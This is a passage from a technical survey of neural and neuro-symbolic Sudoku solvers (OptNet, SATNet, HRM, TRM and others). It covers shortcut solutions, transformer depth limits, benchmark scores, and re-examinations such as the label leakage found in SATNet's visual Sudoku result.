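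Incomplete training data allow wrong solutions that renaming the digits cannot correct. In the earlier example of four sums of the digits 0 to 4, a classifier could read 3 as 0 and 4 as 1, and read the other digits correctly. The four training pairs then become (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1). These are all different, so the system can learn that they give 0, 1, 5 and 6. It then treats 3 the same as 0 and 4 the same as 1, and has learned that 2 and 0 make 5. With the true addition table, this classifier would have produced wrong sums for the last two pairs.

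According to Takemura and colleagues, Bortolotti and colleagues proved that removing all the deterministic joint shortcuts also removes the mixed ones. The result extends the earlier theorem to learned rules, but there are many more maps to remove.

Relabelling the digits in Sudoku leaves its rules unchanged, so the learned rules β′ can be perfect even when the digit names are wrong. Someone who inspected β′ would correctly find that cells in the same row must differ, but could not tell from this that the classifier labels every 3 as a 7. In such a system, the rules and the concepts need to be checked separately.

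### Independent concepts hide uncertainty

If two readings of an image fit the training data equally well, a good system should be unsure between them. In the two-bit XOR task, a system that sees a 0 and a 1 should give probability one half to (0, 1) and one half to (1, 0), since both maps fit the training data. Many neuro-symbolic systems cannot express this distribution because, to keep the calculation manageable, their networks output a separate probability for each concept and treat the concepts as independent given the input.

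Let p be the probability that the first bit is 1 and q the probability that the second is. The system's probability that the bits differ is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q.$$

This equals 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. A network that is undecided between the two readings, with p = q = ½, gives the correct label a probability of only ½, because independence also puts weight on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Training therefore pushes the network to full confidence in one reading, although the data don't determine which reading is correct. The same happens in addition, where the sum of two independent digits is certain only if both digits are. The network's confidence therefore gives users no sign that the symbols might be swapped.

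Marconato and colleagues claimed in 2023 that models with independent concepts cannot express *some* mixtures of shortcuts. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such a model commits to one of the assignments that the data cannot separate, when it should ideally spread probability evenly over them. This is right for XOR and addition, but not in general. In the example of the car that stops for pedestrians and red lights, a network can be certain of the red light and undecided about the pedestrian, and "stop" still has probability 1.

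Known remedies include training several networks to disagree with one another, penalising confidence that the labels do not support, and replacing the independent probabilities with a joint distribution. These methods do not identify the correct interpretation, but they help a person see which concepts need labels, and in XOR one label is enough.

### What networks of fixed depth can compute

The counts above assume that something evaluates the rules exactly. A purely neural system must also do the solver's work itself, and the relevant theory is about network depth. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all parts of the input at once. Solving a puzzle often means making one deduction after another. If a puzzle needs more consecutive deductions than the network has layers, the network must make several in one layer or reach an answer some other way.

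A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. For example, one can track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Run directly, an automaton takes T steps to read T symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can compress these steps, reproducing the run of any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows only like the logarithm of T. This is possible because the effects of two neighbouring steps combine into the effect of one longer step. Combining neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, covers 1,024 symbols in ten rounds.

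They showed that a constant number of layers is enough for a large class of automata. The odd-or-even machine belongs to this class because one layer can count the ones and a further computation can look up whether the count is odd. Other automata, such as one that tracks repeated shuffles of five objects, probably have no constant-depth solution of reasonable size, though this depends on a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory.

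Liu and colleagues call every such shallow solution a shortcut, although their constructions are exact for all inputs up to the length they are built for. A network that learns one from examples can end up with a shortcut in the ordinary sense, which may fail on inputs unlike those in training. Random strings of 100 bits almost always contain between 35 and 65 ones, so training examples barely cover the rest of the lookup from counts to answers, and the network may get a string of the same length with 90 ones wrong. Liu and colleagues observed this sort of brittleness when they trained transformers.

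The construction is impractical for Sudoku because its width grows with the number of states. If each of the 729 combinations of a cell and a digit is either still possible or crossed out, a partly solved grid can be in up to 2⁷²⁹ states.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with majority gates. Even propagation in SAT, without any guessing, is thought to lie outside this class. Full Sudoku, generalised to grids of side n², is thought to be harder still, because Yato and Seta (2003) showed in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles* that it is NP-complete. If several widely held conjectures are true, no transformer of fixed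 depth can solve Sudoku of every size in a single pass.

These theorems do not settle the 9×9 case, because they describe what happens as the problem grows without limit. There are finitely many 9×9 puzzles, so some shallow network solves all of them, if only by acting as a lookup table. That table would be impractically large, since there are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, but the theorems leave open whether a much smaller shallow network would also work.

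The number of deductions is also limited. A puzzle with 17 givens has 64 blanks, so a procedure that fills at least one cell per round finishes within 64 rounds if it never has to guess. A network that applies the same block 64 times is deep enough for this, provided that one application can carry out a round. Systems that fill in one cell at a time, like Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer, run all their layers again for each cell, so the limit on a single pass does not apply to the whole solution. Puzzles that require guessing can take far more steps. The number depends on the puzzle and the solver, and is hard to predict from the size of the grid.

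The positive results prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. In experiments with SimpleLogic, a set of small deduction problems, a network that could represent the correct procedure learned statistical cues instead.

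## Accuracy on unseen puzzles of the same kind

Researchers mostly use test scores to find out what a trained network has learned. In an in-distribution test, they draw the test puzzles the same way as the training puzzles but don't train the network on them. The first claims that neural systems had learned the rules of Sudoku relied on such tests. The systems below all receive the digits as symbols.

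### OptNet and 4×4 grids

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, made an optimisation problem one of the layers of a neural network. For Sudoku, the layer outputs the vector z that solves

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12 z^{T}Qz+q^{T}z\quad\text{subject to } Az=b,\ z\ge 0.$$

On a 4×4 grid, z has 64 entries, one for each combination of a cell and a digit, and q encodes the givens. The rules fit into Az = b because each one requires certain entries to add up to 1, such as the four entries for one cell or the four entries for the digit 3 in one row. Amos and Kolter did not specify A, so the network had to learn it during training. They got a gradient by differentiating the equations that hold at the optimum, which shows how the solution shifts when A changes slightly.

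Amos and Kolter trained their OptNet layer on 9,000 4×4 Sudoku puzzles and tested it on 1,000 others, where it did much better than a convolutional network (a type designed to find local patterns in images). They concluded that it "learns most of the correct hard constraints". But there are only 288 completed 4×4 grids. If the puzzles sampled them evenly, each solution occurred about 31 times in the training set, and a system could do well by memorising all 288 and choosing the one that fits the given numbers. So I don't think this result shows much about whether the layer learned the rules. OptNet is also hard to scale, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of variables, and a 9×9 grid has 729.

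### SATNet's layer

Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), in *SATNet*, built a layer that could handle 9×9 grids. It starts from MAXSAT, the problem of finding the assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. MAXSAT itself gives no useful gradient, since a small change to the problem either leaves the best assignment as it was or flips some variables outright. SATNet therefore replaces each true-or-false variable with a vector of length 1 that can turn smoothly. One further vector, v⊤, stands for "true", and the angle to it gives a probability:

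$$P(i\text{ is true})=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(-v_i^{T}v_\top)$$

A vector has probability 1 if it points the same way as v⊤, 0 if it points the opposite way, and ½ if it is at a right angle to v⊤.

The clauses become a matrix S, with a row for each clause and a column for each variable, plus a column for v⊤. Apart from a scaling factor, an entry is 1 if the clause contains the variable, −1 if it contains its negation, and 0 if it contains neither. The entry for v⊤ is −1. The layer looks for the unit vectors that minimise

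$$\sum_{j}\Big\|\sum_{i} S_{ji}\,v_i\Big\|^{2},$$

where j runs over the clauses and i over the variables and v⊤. For the clause "A or B", the inner sum is v_A + v_B − v⊤. If either variable is true, or both are, this sum has length 1 and costs 1. If both are false, it has length 3 and costs 9. The relaxation thus penalises exactly the right assignments for clauses with two conditions. With three conditions it is only approximate, because a satisfied clause costs 0 or 4, depending on how many conditions hold, and a violated one costs 16.

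SATNet learns S from random starting values, and the entries can be any real numbers, so a row can express more than a clause. For example, a row could put weight 1 on each of the nine statements that place a 3 somewhere in the top row of the grid, and weight 7 on v⊤. One true statement and eight false ones then give 1 − 8 + 7 = 0, while any other number of true statements gives a positive cost. Sudoku has 324 rules of this "exactly one" form, which 324 rows of S could hold: one for each of the 81 cells, and nine for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Wang, Donti and colleagues used 600 rows in S and added 300 auxiliary variables with no fixed meaning. The layer was large enough to hold the full rules, but they did not check whether the trained matrix contained them.

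To solve a puzzle, the layer fixes the vectors of the givens, points the unknown vectors in random directions, and then updates the unknown ones in turn. While the others stay fixed, the part of the cost that depends on one vector v_i is proportional to the product of v_i and

$$g_i=\sum_{j\ne i}(s_i^{T}s_j)\,v_j,$$

where s_i is the column of S for variable i. The best choice is v_i = −g_i/‖g_i‖, which means that each vector turns directly away from a weighted sum of the others. The layer repeats these updates until the vectors stop moving. With enough dimensions (about 46 for this Sudoku layer), the updates provably reach the best solution of the relaxed problem. They involve no guessing or backtracking, and MAXSAT itself is NP-hard, so the layer could return a wrong grid for some puzzles even if S were perfect.

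Training must also find out how the answer depends on S. Backpropagating through every update would require storing them all. Instead, Wang, Donti and colleagues use the fact that v_i = −g_i/‖g_i‖ holds for every unknown vector once the updates have settled. Differentiating this equation gives a linear system, since a change in S moves one vector, which moves the others in turn. The layer solves the system with a second series of one-at-a-time updates. The result is a matrix U whose columns describe how the loss responds to a small push on each vector after all the others have readjusted. If V is the matrix of the vectors themselves, their formula for the gradient simplifies to

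$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial S}=-S\,(U^{T}V+V^{T}U).$$

A similar formula gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which let them attach a digit reader and train it together with the layer.

### SATNet's score and the permutation test

Wang, Donti and colleagues trained the layer on 9,000 boards and tested it on 1,000 others. It received each board as a flat list of 729 bits and a mask that marked the unknown ones. After 100 passes through the training data, it solved 98.3% of the test boards. A ten-layer convolutional network solved 72.6% of its training boards but almost none of the test boards. When it also received the mask, it solved 91.4% of the training boards and 15.1% of the test boards.

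SATNet failed on about 0.2% of its 9,000 training boards (roughly 18) and 1.7% of the 1,000 test boards (roughly 17). If S encoded exactly the right rules and all the errors came from the approximate solver, the failure rates should be about the same on both sets. The gap suggests that S also fits some peculiarities of the training boards, although the effect is small.

To rule out reliance on the grid's layout, Wang, Donti and colleagues then applied one reordering of the 729 bits to every board, mask and solution, and trained new networks on the scrambled data. The two convolutional networks now solved none of the test boards, while SATNet again solved 98.3%. The researchers presented this as evidence that the architecture "truly learns the rules of the game, as opposed to overfitting to locality".

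The test on scrambled boards shows that SATNet cannot have relied on which cells are next to each other, but this was predictable without running it. SATNet's architecture does not encode which bits are neighbours, and every variable starts with a random vector and a random column of S, so reordering the bits only reorders the columns. Apart from the random starting values and the order of the updates, training on scrambled boards is the same computation as training on ordinary ones. SATNet would therefore have scored the same on both whatever it had learned.

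For the same reason, the test can't rule out any shortcut that doesn't depend on layout. The boards had about 36 givens on average. If SATNet had learned only a partial set of constraints that is usually enough to solve such boards, scrambling the bits would scramble those constraints too, and they would work as well as before. The same is true of any statistical cue in how the puzzles' makers chose the givens. Detecting such a shortcut would require changing the puzzles in a way that breaks it.

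### Messages between cells

Palm, Paquet and Winther (2018), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, had already reached similar accuracy on 9×9 Sudoku with a different design. Their network keeps a vector for each cell and links every two cells that must differ. In each round, a small network computes a message for every link from the vectors at its two ends. A second network then updates each cell's vector using the sum of the incoming messages. Every cell and round uses the same two networks. During training, the loss compares the network's answer after each round with the solution, so early rounds also receive a training signal.

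Wang, Donti and colleagues point out that information about which cells interact is built into this design by hand. The network still has to learn what the links mean, but it learns this once for all of them, whereas SATNet has to find every interacting pair from the data. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of rule learning than it is for SATNet. It is better evidence that a network can learn to carry out a long series of deductions, because this network has no separate solver.

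### HRM and TRM

Later work kept the repeated rounds but dropped the hand-made links. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a network, HRM, and a harder benchmark, Sudoku-Extreme. They argued that existing datasets were too easy. Elementary techniques solve every puzzle in the most popular one, and puzzles with 17 givens often have direct solutions too. Sudoku-Extreme combines about 1.1 million puzzles from easy sources with 3.1 million from collections that enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. A fast conventional solver backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle. Puzzles with 17 givens are only one of the benchmark's sources, although *Speed is Confidence* (2026) describes it as a set of them.

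The test set has 422,786 puzzles, and none of them is a rearranged or relabelled version of a training puzzle. The standard training set has only 1,000 puzzles, which Wang, Li and colleagues expanded by relabelling the digits and rearranging bands of the grid. This is legitimate, but the network then learns from more than 1,000 examples. The relabelled copies also give it information about the rules, because they show that the digits are interchangeable.

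HRM is a recurrent reasoning model, a small network that applies the same block repeatedly to refine an internal state. The state has a fast part, z_L, and a slow part, z_H, each with its own transformer. With x as the encoded puzzle, one cycle consists of

$$z_L\leftarrow f_L(z_L,z_H,x)\ \text{ repeated } T \text{ times, then}\quad z_H\leftarrow f_H(z_H,z_L).$$

Each outer step consists of a fixed number of cycles, after which an output layer produces a complete grid from z_H. Training compares this grid with the solution and updates HRM's weights after each outer step. The next outer step continues from the same state, but gradients do not pass back to the previous one. HRM thus learns to improve whatever state it starts from. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), which compares HRM and its successor TRM with a variant that treats all digits alike, reports that both normally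 run 16 outer steps at test time.

Within an outer step, HRM computes gradients only through the last update of each part and treats everything earlier as constant. The justification assumes that the state has settled at a fixed point z* = F(z*). If J is the derivative of F with respect to the state, the exact gradient at such a point is

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial\theta}=(I-J)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}=(I+J+J^2+\cdots)\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta},$$

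and HRM keeps only the first term, I. For example, repeating the update z ← 0.5z + θ leads to z = 2θ, whose derivative is 2. The one-step gradient is 1, so it has the right sign but half the size. With many dimensions, the missing terms can also change the direction. The approximation saves a great deal of memory, but its justification fails if the state never settles.

Trained on the 1,000 augmented puzzles, HRM solved 55.0% of the test set. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same puzzles, solved almost none of it. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained the transformer on all 3.8 million training puzzles, it solved 16.9%. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that recurrent networks far outperformed non-recurrent ones under HRM's training procedure. HRM got its near-perfect score on complex Sudoku by training on the 3.8 million puzzles, although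 the claim of "nearly perfect performance" in the HRM paper's abstract comes immediately after a mention of the 1,000 training samples.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which scored much higher. A single two-layer network updates both parts of the state and receives the encoded puzzle only when updating z_L. The Sudoku version has about 5 million parameters, compared with HRM's 27 million, and replaces attention with learned connections between fixed positions in the grid. TRM also computes gradients through the whole last cycle instead of only the final updates, so its training doesn't depend on the state having settled (*Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2026).

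This small network does a lot of computation by reusing its two layers. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists a configuration in which each outer step has three cycles, and each cycle updates z_L six times and z_H once. That makes 21 passes through the two layers per outer step, or 672 layer applications over 16 outer steps. The limits on what a shallow transformer can do in one pass therefore matter little at this grid size.

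TRM's published score on Sudoku-Extreme is 87.4%. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) note that this figure and HRM's 55.0% each come from a single training run. When they trained TRM three times with the official code, it averaged 83.6%.

### Later scores on Sudoku-Extreme

Most of the progress since TRM has come from trying each puzzle more than once. TRM always gives the same answer to the same puzzle. Baek and colleagues built a related model, GRAM, that adds learned random noise to the slow part of its state. One run of GRAM solved 86.6% of puzzles, and a majority vote over 20 runs solved 96.1%. They also gave TRM more computation, and it reached 92.1% with 320 outer steps. Starting TRM from 20 random states and taking a vote gave 91.2%.

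Noise also helps when it is added only after training. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) took a trained TRM that solved 87.3% of puzzles, ran it 100 times per puzzle with random noise, and chose one answer using TRM's learned prediction of whether its answer is correct. This raised the score to 98.75%. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026) used a learned guide to steer the random runs and raised the score from 85.9% to 98.0%.

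These gains help to explain TRM's failures. With unchanged weights, 100 runs solved about nine in ten of the puzzles that the single run had failed, so what TRM had learned about the constraints was enough to solve those puzzles, even though the single run ended at a wrong answer. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 99.06% of puzzles. Because each puzzle has only one valid answer, using an exact rule checker to choose among the 100 would reach that figure. Using TRM's own estimate of correctness came within about 0.3 percentage points of it, so the estimate is reliable, at least on puzzles like these.

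He and Wu (2026), in *The Lagrangian Brain*, report the highest score with a very different method. Their preprint is mainly a theory of the brain, but it includes a Sudoku solver that learns without gradients. The solver treats each grid as a set of statements of the form "this cell contains this digit". It searches 1,000 solved grids for groups of statements in which the same number are true in every grid, then records the pairs within each group that are never true together. This recovered the rules exactly, as 243 groups (one for each digit in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes) and 7,290 forbidden pairs (nine for each of the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box). A hundred grids were enough to find the groups.

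To solve a puzzle, the system starts from a filled grid and changes one cell at a time, while the penalty for each violated rule grows until the violation ends. It solved 422,759 of the 422,786 test puzzles within a fixed number of changes, and the other 27 when run longer. The comparison with TRM is somewhat unfair, because He and Wu chose in advance to look for constant sums and forbidden pairs, and Sudoku's rules have that form. Still, the result suggests that finding the rules in solved grids is the easy part for a learner that looks for the right kind of rule.

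| System | How it answers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | one run | 55.0% |
| TRM, published | one run | 87.4% |
| TRM, retrained by Baek and colleagues | one run | 83.6% |
| GRAM | one run | 86.6% |
| GRAM | majority vote over 20 runs | 96.1% |
| TRM in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* | guided random runs | 98.0% |
| TRM in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* | one answer chosen from 100 random runs | 98.75% |
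| Solver of He and Wu | one run with exact rules | 99.99% |

### From a test score to a claim about rules

An in-distribution test is a good way to detect memorisation. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) trained a different recurrent transformer on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, with 1,000 augmented versions of each. It solved essentially all of the training puzzles but only 6–8% of unseen ones. With the full training set of 3.83 million, the same design solved about 57%. TRM's score on unseen puzzles after training on 1,000 therefore reflects something that transfers.

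The test also limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be on puzzles from the same source. With 1,000 test boards, SATNet's 98.3% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 97.3% and 98.9%. Even a perfect score on 1,000 boards would be compatible with failure on up to about 0.3% of puzzles from that source. With 422,786 test puzzles, sampling error is negligible, but accuracy can still differ noticeably between training runs. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, the FPRM model solved 66.1% of the test set with one random seed and 76.1% with another. In the same paper, TRM's accuracy on unseen puzzles declined late in training, so its score also depends on when training stops.

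A low score does not show that a system lacks the rules. He and Wu gave their exact rules to two standard local search methods, which repeatedly change cells to reduce the number of violations. Each solved only about 37% of a sample of 1,000 puzzles. Their own solver solved none when they removed the growing penalties. HRM's higher score of 55.0% therefore does not show that it has a better grasp of the rules than the two local search methods.

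A high score may depend on something other than the rules, such as each test puzzle having only one solution. Baek and colleagues also trained TRM to complete partly filled chessboards so that no queen attacks another, a task that can have several correct answers. TRM gave a valid answer for 66.8% of 8×8 boards, which had 1.65 solutions on average, and for 17.5% of 10×10 boards, which had 2.93. GRAM reached 99.5% and 89.7% with a single run. TRM probably does worse because it is trained on different solutions to the same board and learns an invalid compromise between them. A network that had learned the constraint and how to search with it could return any one of the solutions. In Sudoku, the training target is the only valid grid, so the score doesn't show whether a network has learned to predict the target or to find a valid grid.

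The test set also determines which failures can show up. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM, which solves many extremely hard puzzles, can fail on a puzzle with a single blank cell. Sudoku-Extreme contains no puzzles that easy, so testing on it would not reveal this failure.

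## Re-examinations of reported results

An accurate test score can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the network received help that the task description leaves out, or if its designers credit a component that contributes little. Researchers have found both problems by rerunning published code with one change. The best-documented cases are SATNet's result on visual Sudoku and HRM's results on Sudoku and on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles.

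### SATNet's result on visual Sudoku

Wang, Donti and colleagues tested SATNet on pictures of puzzles as well as on symbols. Every cell held a handwritten MNIST digit, with a 0 in the blank cells. A small convolutional network, the digit reader, turned each picture into probabilities, which the SATNet layer used as its givens to fill in the blanks. After joint training on 9,000 boards, the two parts solved 93.6% of the training boards and 63.2% of the 1,000 test boards. The better of two purely convolutional networks solved 0.1% of the test boards.

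The paper describes this as "end-to-end learning of the 'rules of the game' directly from pictorial inputs", and its abstract calls the learning "minimally supervised". The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

A year later, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found label leakage in the published code. The loss covered the whole completed grid, so it had two parts:

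$$\ell=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{givens}}\text{BCE}(z_i,l_i)+\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{blanks}}\text{BCE}(z_o,l_o)$$

Here z is the system's probability for one bit of the grid, l is the correct value of that bit, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct value falls.

In symbolic Sudoku the first sum is always zero, because SATNet copies the givens to its output unchanged. In visual Sudoku the values it copies are the digit reader's predictions. If the reader gives an image of a 3 only a 0.2 probability of being a 3, that bit adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, to the sum, and training raises the probability directly, regardless of the rest of the board. With 36.2 givens per board on average, the 9,000 boards therefore provide about 326,000 labelled digits in each pass through the data.

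Chang and colleagues left the givens out of the loss and trained each version with ten random seeds. The averages were:

| Task and loss | Training boards solved | Test boards solved |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, original loss | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Symbolic, givens left out | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Visual, original loss | 18.5% | 11.9% |
| Visual, givens left out | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the leaked labels, SATNet's digit reader never did better than chance. This refutes the claim that SATNet had learned the digits and the rules together from solved puzzles, but it does not affect the result on symbolic Sudoku. Learning both together may still be possible, since the labels of the blank cells carry indirect information about the givens that SATNet's training did not use.

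The average for the original visual version was surprisingly low because eight of the ten runs solved nothing, even with the leak. The other two must have solved about 60% of the test boards each to produce that average. In those two runs, the digit reader rapidly learned to classify digits during the first few passes through the data, and the SATNet layer began to solve puzzles only afterward. In most of the failed runs, the reader learned slowly and the SATNet layer never adapted to it. Chang and colleagues point out that anyone who has the digit labels would do better to train the reader on them first.

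### A smaller test of symbol grounding

Visual Sudoku is a demanding test, because a system must read about 36 digits correctly to solve one board. Chang and colleagues devised an easier one, the MNIST mapping problem, in which the system sees a single digit image and must switch on the matching one of ten output variables. A digit reader first turns the image into values for ten unlabeled input variables, and a SATNet layer must then map these to the outputs. Each part is easy on its own, but the test checks whether they can learn a consistent code together. The digit reader may encode a 3 as a 7, provided that the SATNet layer learns to translate 7 back into 3.

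SATNet often failed even here. When the digit reader and the SATNet layer both used a learning rate of 0.001, nine of ten runs did no better than chance. Lowering the digit reader's rate to 0.00001 brought the average accuracy to 96.3% with no failures. This is plausibly because the digit reader gets no useful signal until the SATNet layer has settled on some connection, so it should change slowly until then. With leaked labels, the digit reader has to learn first instead. Changing the digit reader's optimiser and the output function raised accuracy to 99.1%. A network with two ordinary layers in place of SATNet averaged 72.1%, with three failures in ten runs.

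Too few clauses or too many auxiliary variables also caused failures. Even with the better settings, every model that Chang and colleagues tried on visual Sudoku still failed without the leaked labels.

### Did the original paper claim symbol grounding?

NeurIPS accepted the critique and in 2020 published its four reviews, which disagree about what the critique refutes. The first reviewer called the framing a strawman because the SATNet paper never mentions symbol grounding and the stated purpose of its visual experiment was to show that the layer could work inside a larger network. The second denied that there was any leakage, arguing that the labels were meant to reach the digit reader and that the system doesn't use them when it makes predictions. The fourth described the problem as a bug that partly invalidates the SATNet paper's main claim.

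Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "end-to-end". SATNet was end-to-end in the sense that gradients flowed through every component, but not in the sense of learning without labels for its intermediate steps. Chang and colleagues promised to discuss both meanings and soften their tone, after which the first reviewer raised the paper's score from 6 to 7 and the second from 4 to 5.

The reviewers are right that the SATNet paper makes no explicit claim about grounding. But a reader who saw "minimally supervised" and "directly from pictorial inputs" would be unlikely to guess that the network was trained with labels for every given digit. The second reviewer's argument about predictions also does not address leakage, which concerns what the network learned from. Labels used only in training are enough to make the task easier.

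The same reviewer offered another explanation for the failed runs, that scoring whole boards gives even a mediocre digit reader a very low score. A reader with 90% accuracy would read all the givens correctly on only about 2% of boards. This doesn't explain why the failed runs stayed at 0%, because 2% of the 9,000 training boards would be nearly 200 solved boards.

### Repairing SATNet

The second reviewer also doubted that any architecture could learn visual Sudoku from 9,000 examples without labels for the givens. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) did this on the same dataset in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, by having the model learn most of the perception before training on the puzzles.

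They first sorted the digit images into nine clusters by appearance, using InfoGAN, a generative network that needs no labels. A successful run puts about 95% of the digits in the right cluster. They then trained a smaller digit-reading network to reproduce the clusters. This network can distinguish a 3 from a 7, but its clusters are not yet matched to the labels "3" and "7".

To find the names, they froze the digit reader and trained the SATNet layer on cluster numbers, which works because the rules of Sudoku are the same whatever the symbols are called. The layer fills the blank cells with cluster numbers, while the training labels for those cells are real digits. The Symbol Grounding Loss measures how well the two can be matched:

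$$\mathcal{L}=1-\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\ \max_{j}\ \exp\big[-\text{BCE}(y_j,\hat y_i)\big]$$

ŷᵢ lists each cell's predicted probability of belonging to cluster i, and yⱼ marks the cells whose label is digit j. The exponential is 1 when the two lists are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. In training, Topan and colleagues replaced the maximum with a smoother function. The formula alone does not stop two clusters from matching the same digit, so it relies on each cell's nine probabilities adding up to about 1.

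At this stage the layer filled only 22.3% of cells correctly, about twice the rate of guessing, but this was enough to match each cluster to its digit. Training had to stop before the layer overfitted. The researchers then fixed the matching, switched to the ordinary loss and trained both parts to completion. An optional last step added a "proofreader", a layer between the digit reader and SATNet that initially passes its input through almost unchanged. It raised the share of solved boards from 62.8% to 64.8%, a difference within the variation between runs.

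| System | Labels for the givens | Boards solved | Cells correct | Givens read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | yes | 66.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| SATNet | no | 0% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
| Topan and colleagues | no | 64.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |

SATNet with labels scores about what a separately trained digit reader and Sudoku solver would score together. A reader with 99.0% accuracy gets all the givens on a board (36.2 on average) right about 69.5% of the time, and the symbolic version of SATNet solved 96.6% of boards in the same study. Multiplying the two gives 67%, close to the observed 66.5%. The same calculation for the repaired system gives 65%. The SATNet layer evidently does little to correct misread digits. When Topan and colleagues changed one given in each symbolic puzzle, SATNet found the original solution for at most about 3% of boards.

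The 66.5% is an average over five runs, none of which showed the failures that Chang and colleagues saw in eight out of ten runs. Topan and colleagues reproduced those failures, then removed them by fixing a small bug in the gradient calculation and taking the predictions for the givens directly from the digit reader instead of from SATNet's output. The second change leaves the values the same but alters the gradients. The instability therefore came from the implementation, but the leakage was a real problem.

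The repaired system still needs a fair amount of supervision, including the correct digit for every blank cell in the training puzzles and the number of classes, nine. It also needs images that fall into the right clusters by appearance alone. The method failed when clustering accuracy dropped below roughly 88%, which happened in four of ten InfoGAN runs. The 64.8% figure seems to cover only the successful runs, since clustering accuracy in those experiments was 95.6% with little variation. MNIST digits are unusually easy to cluster, and photographs whose classes differ in subtler ways would probably be harder. The system used the puzzles only to match the nine clusters to digits and for some fine-tuning, which is much less than learning to recognize digits from the rules.

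### HRM without its hierarchy

Critics of HRM have mostly accepted its scores but questioned the explanation for them. Wang, Li and colleagues attributed its success to its division into a slow planning part and a fast working part, which they modelled on the brain. Besides Sudoku, they tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which each task has its own hidden rule for transforming one grid into another. The solver sees two or three example pairs and has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, ahead of some much larger language models of the time.

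HRM's reported result held up reasonably well when ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the model for *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 tasks that are not available online. ARC Prize considers the drop from HRM's score on the public tasks to be on the high side of normal variation, but notes that overfitting to those tasks could have lowered the score to 10% or less.

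ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two-part block with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer steps that feed the state back in for refinement. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning, and the two performed equally with a single outer step. Some of HRM's remaining advantage may come from doing more computation than the transformer with the same number of parameters.

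This seems to contradict the original paper, which reported that HRM scored more than twice as high as a transformer. But HRM had two things the transformer lacked, the hierarchy and a learned mechanism for deciding how many outer steps to take. The outer steps matter much more than the hierarchy. Going from one to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using more outer steps during training rather than at test time. A network trained with up to 16 outer steps but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

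Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, went further and removed the slow part, replacing the two four-layer parts with one eight-layer part that updates a single state. In experiments centred on Sudoku, this version performed about as well as HRM or slightly better, and took 1 hour 48 minutes to run instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Ge and colleagues call it equivalent to a plain eight-layer transformer, but the eight-layer transformer in the original paper solved almost no Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The two probably differ because Ge and colleagues' version still refines its state over repeated outer steps.

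Their result also bears on the comparison with the brain. Wang, Li and colleagues found that HRM's slow state varied along about three times as many dimensions as its fast state after training on Sudoku, and that an untrained network showed no such difference. They compared this with a similar ratio in the mouse cortex but said the evidence was only correlational. If a network with a single state does equally well, the separation between slow and fast states may be real but isn't needed to reach the same score.

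The learned stopping mechanism contributed little to accuracy either. During training, HRM learns when to stop, but its released code does not use this at test time and almost always runs the maximum number of steps. When Ge and colleagues used the learned stopping rule at test time, accuracy did not improve. TRM later provided further evidence that a hierarchy is unnecessary. It is a single network of about 7 million parameters and scores roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

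### What HRM learned from on ARC-AGI

HRM's training data for ARC-AGI-1 included the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. The original paper discloses this, and ARC Prize says explicitly that it is not data leakage, because HRM was not trained on the test answers. Any solver is supposed to learn from the demonstration pairs, but HRM is unusual in doing so only through training. When it answers, it receives the new grid and an identifier for the task, but no examples. Any information it has about the task's rule must therefore already be in its weights, and it cannot attempt a task whose identifier was missing from training.

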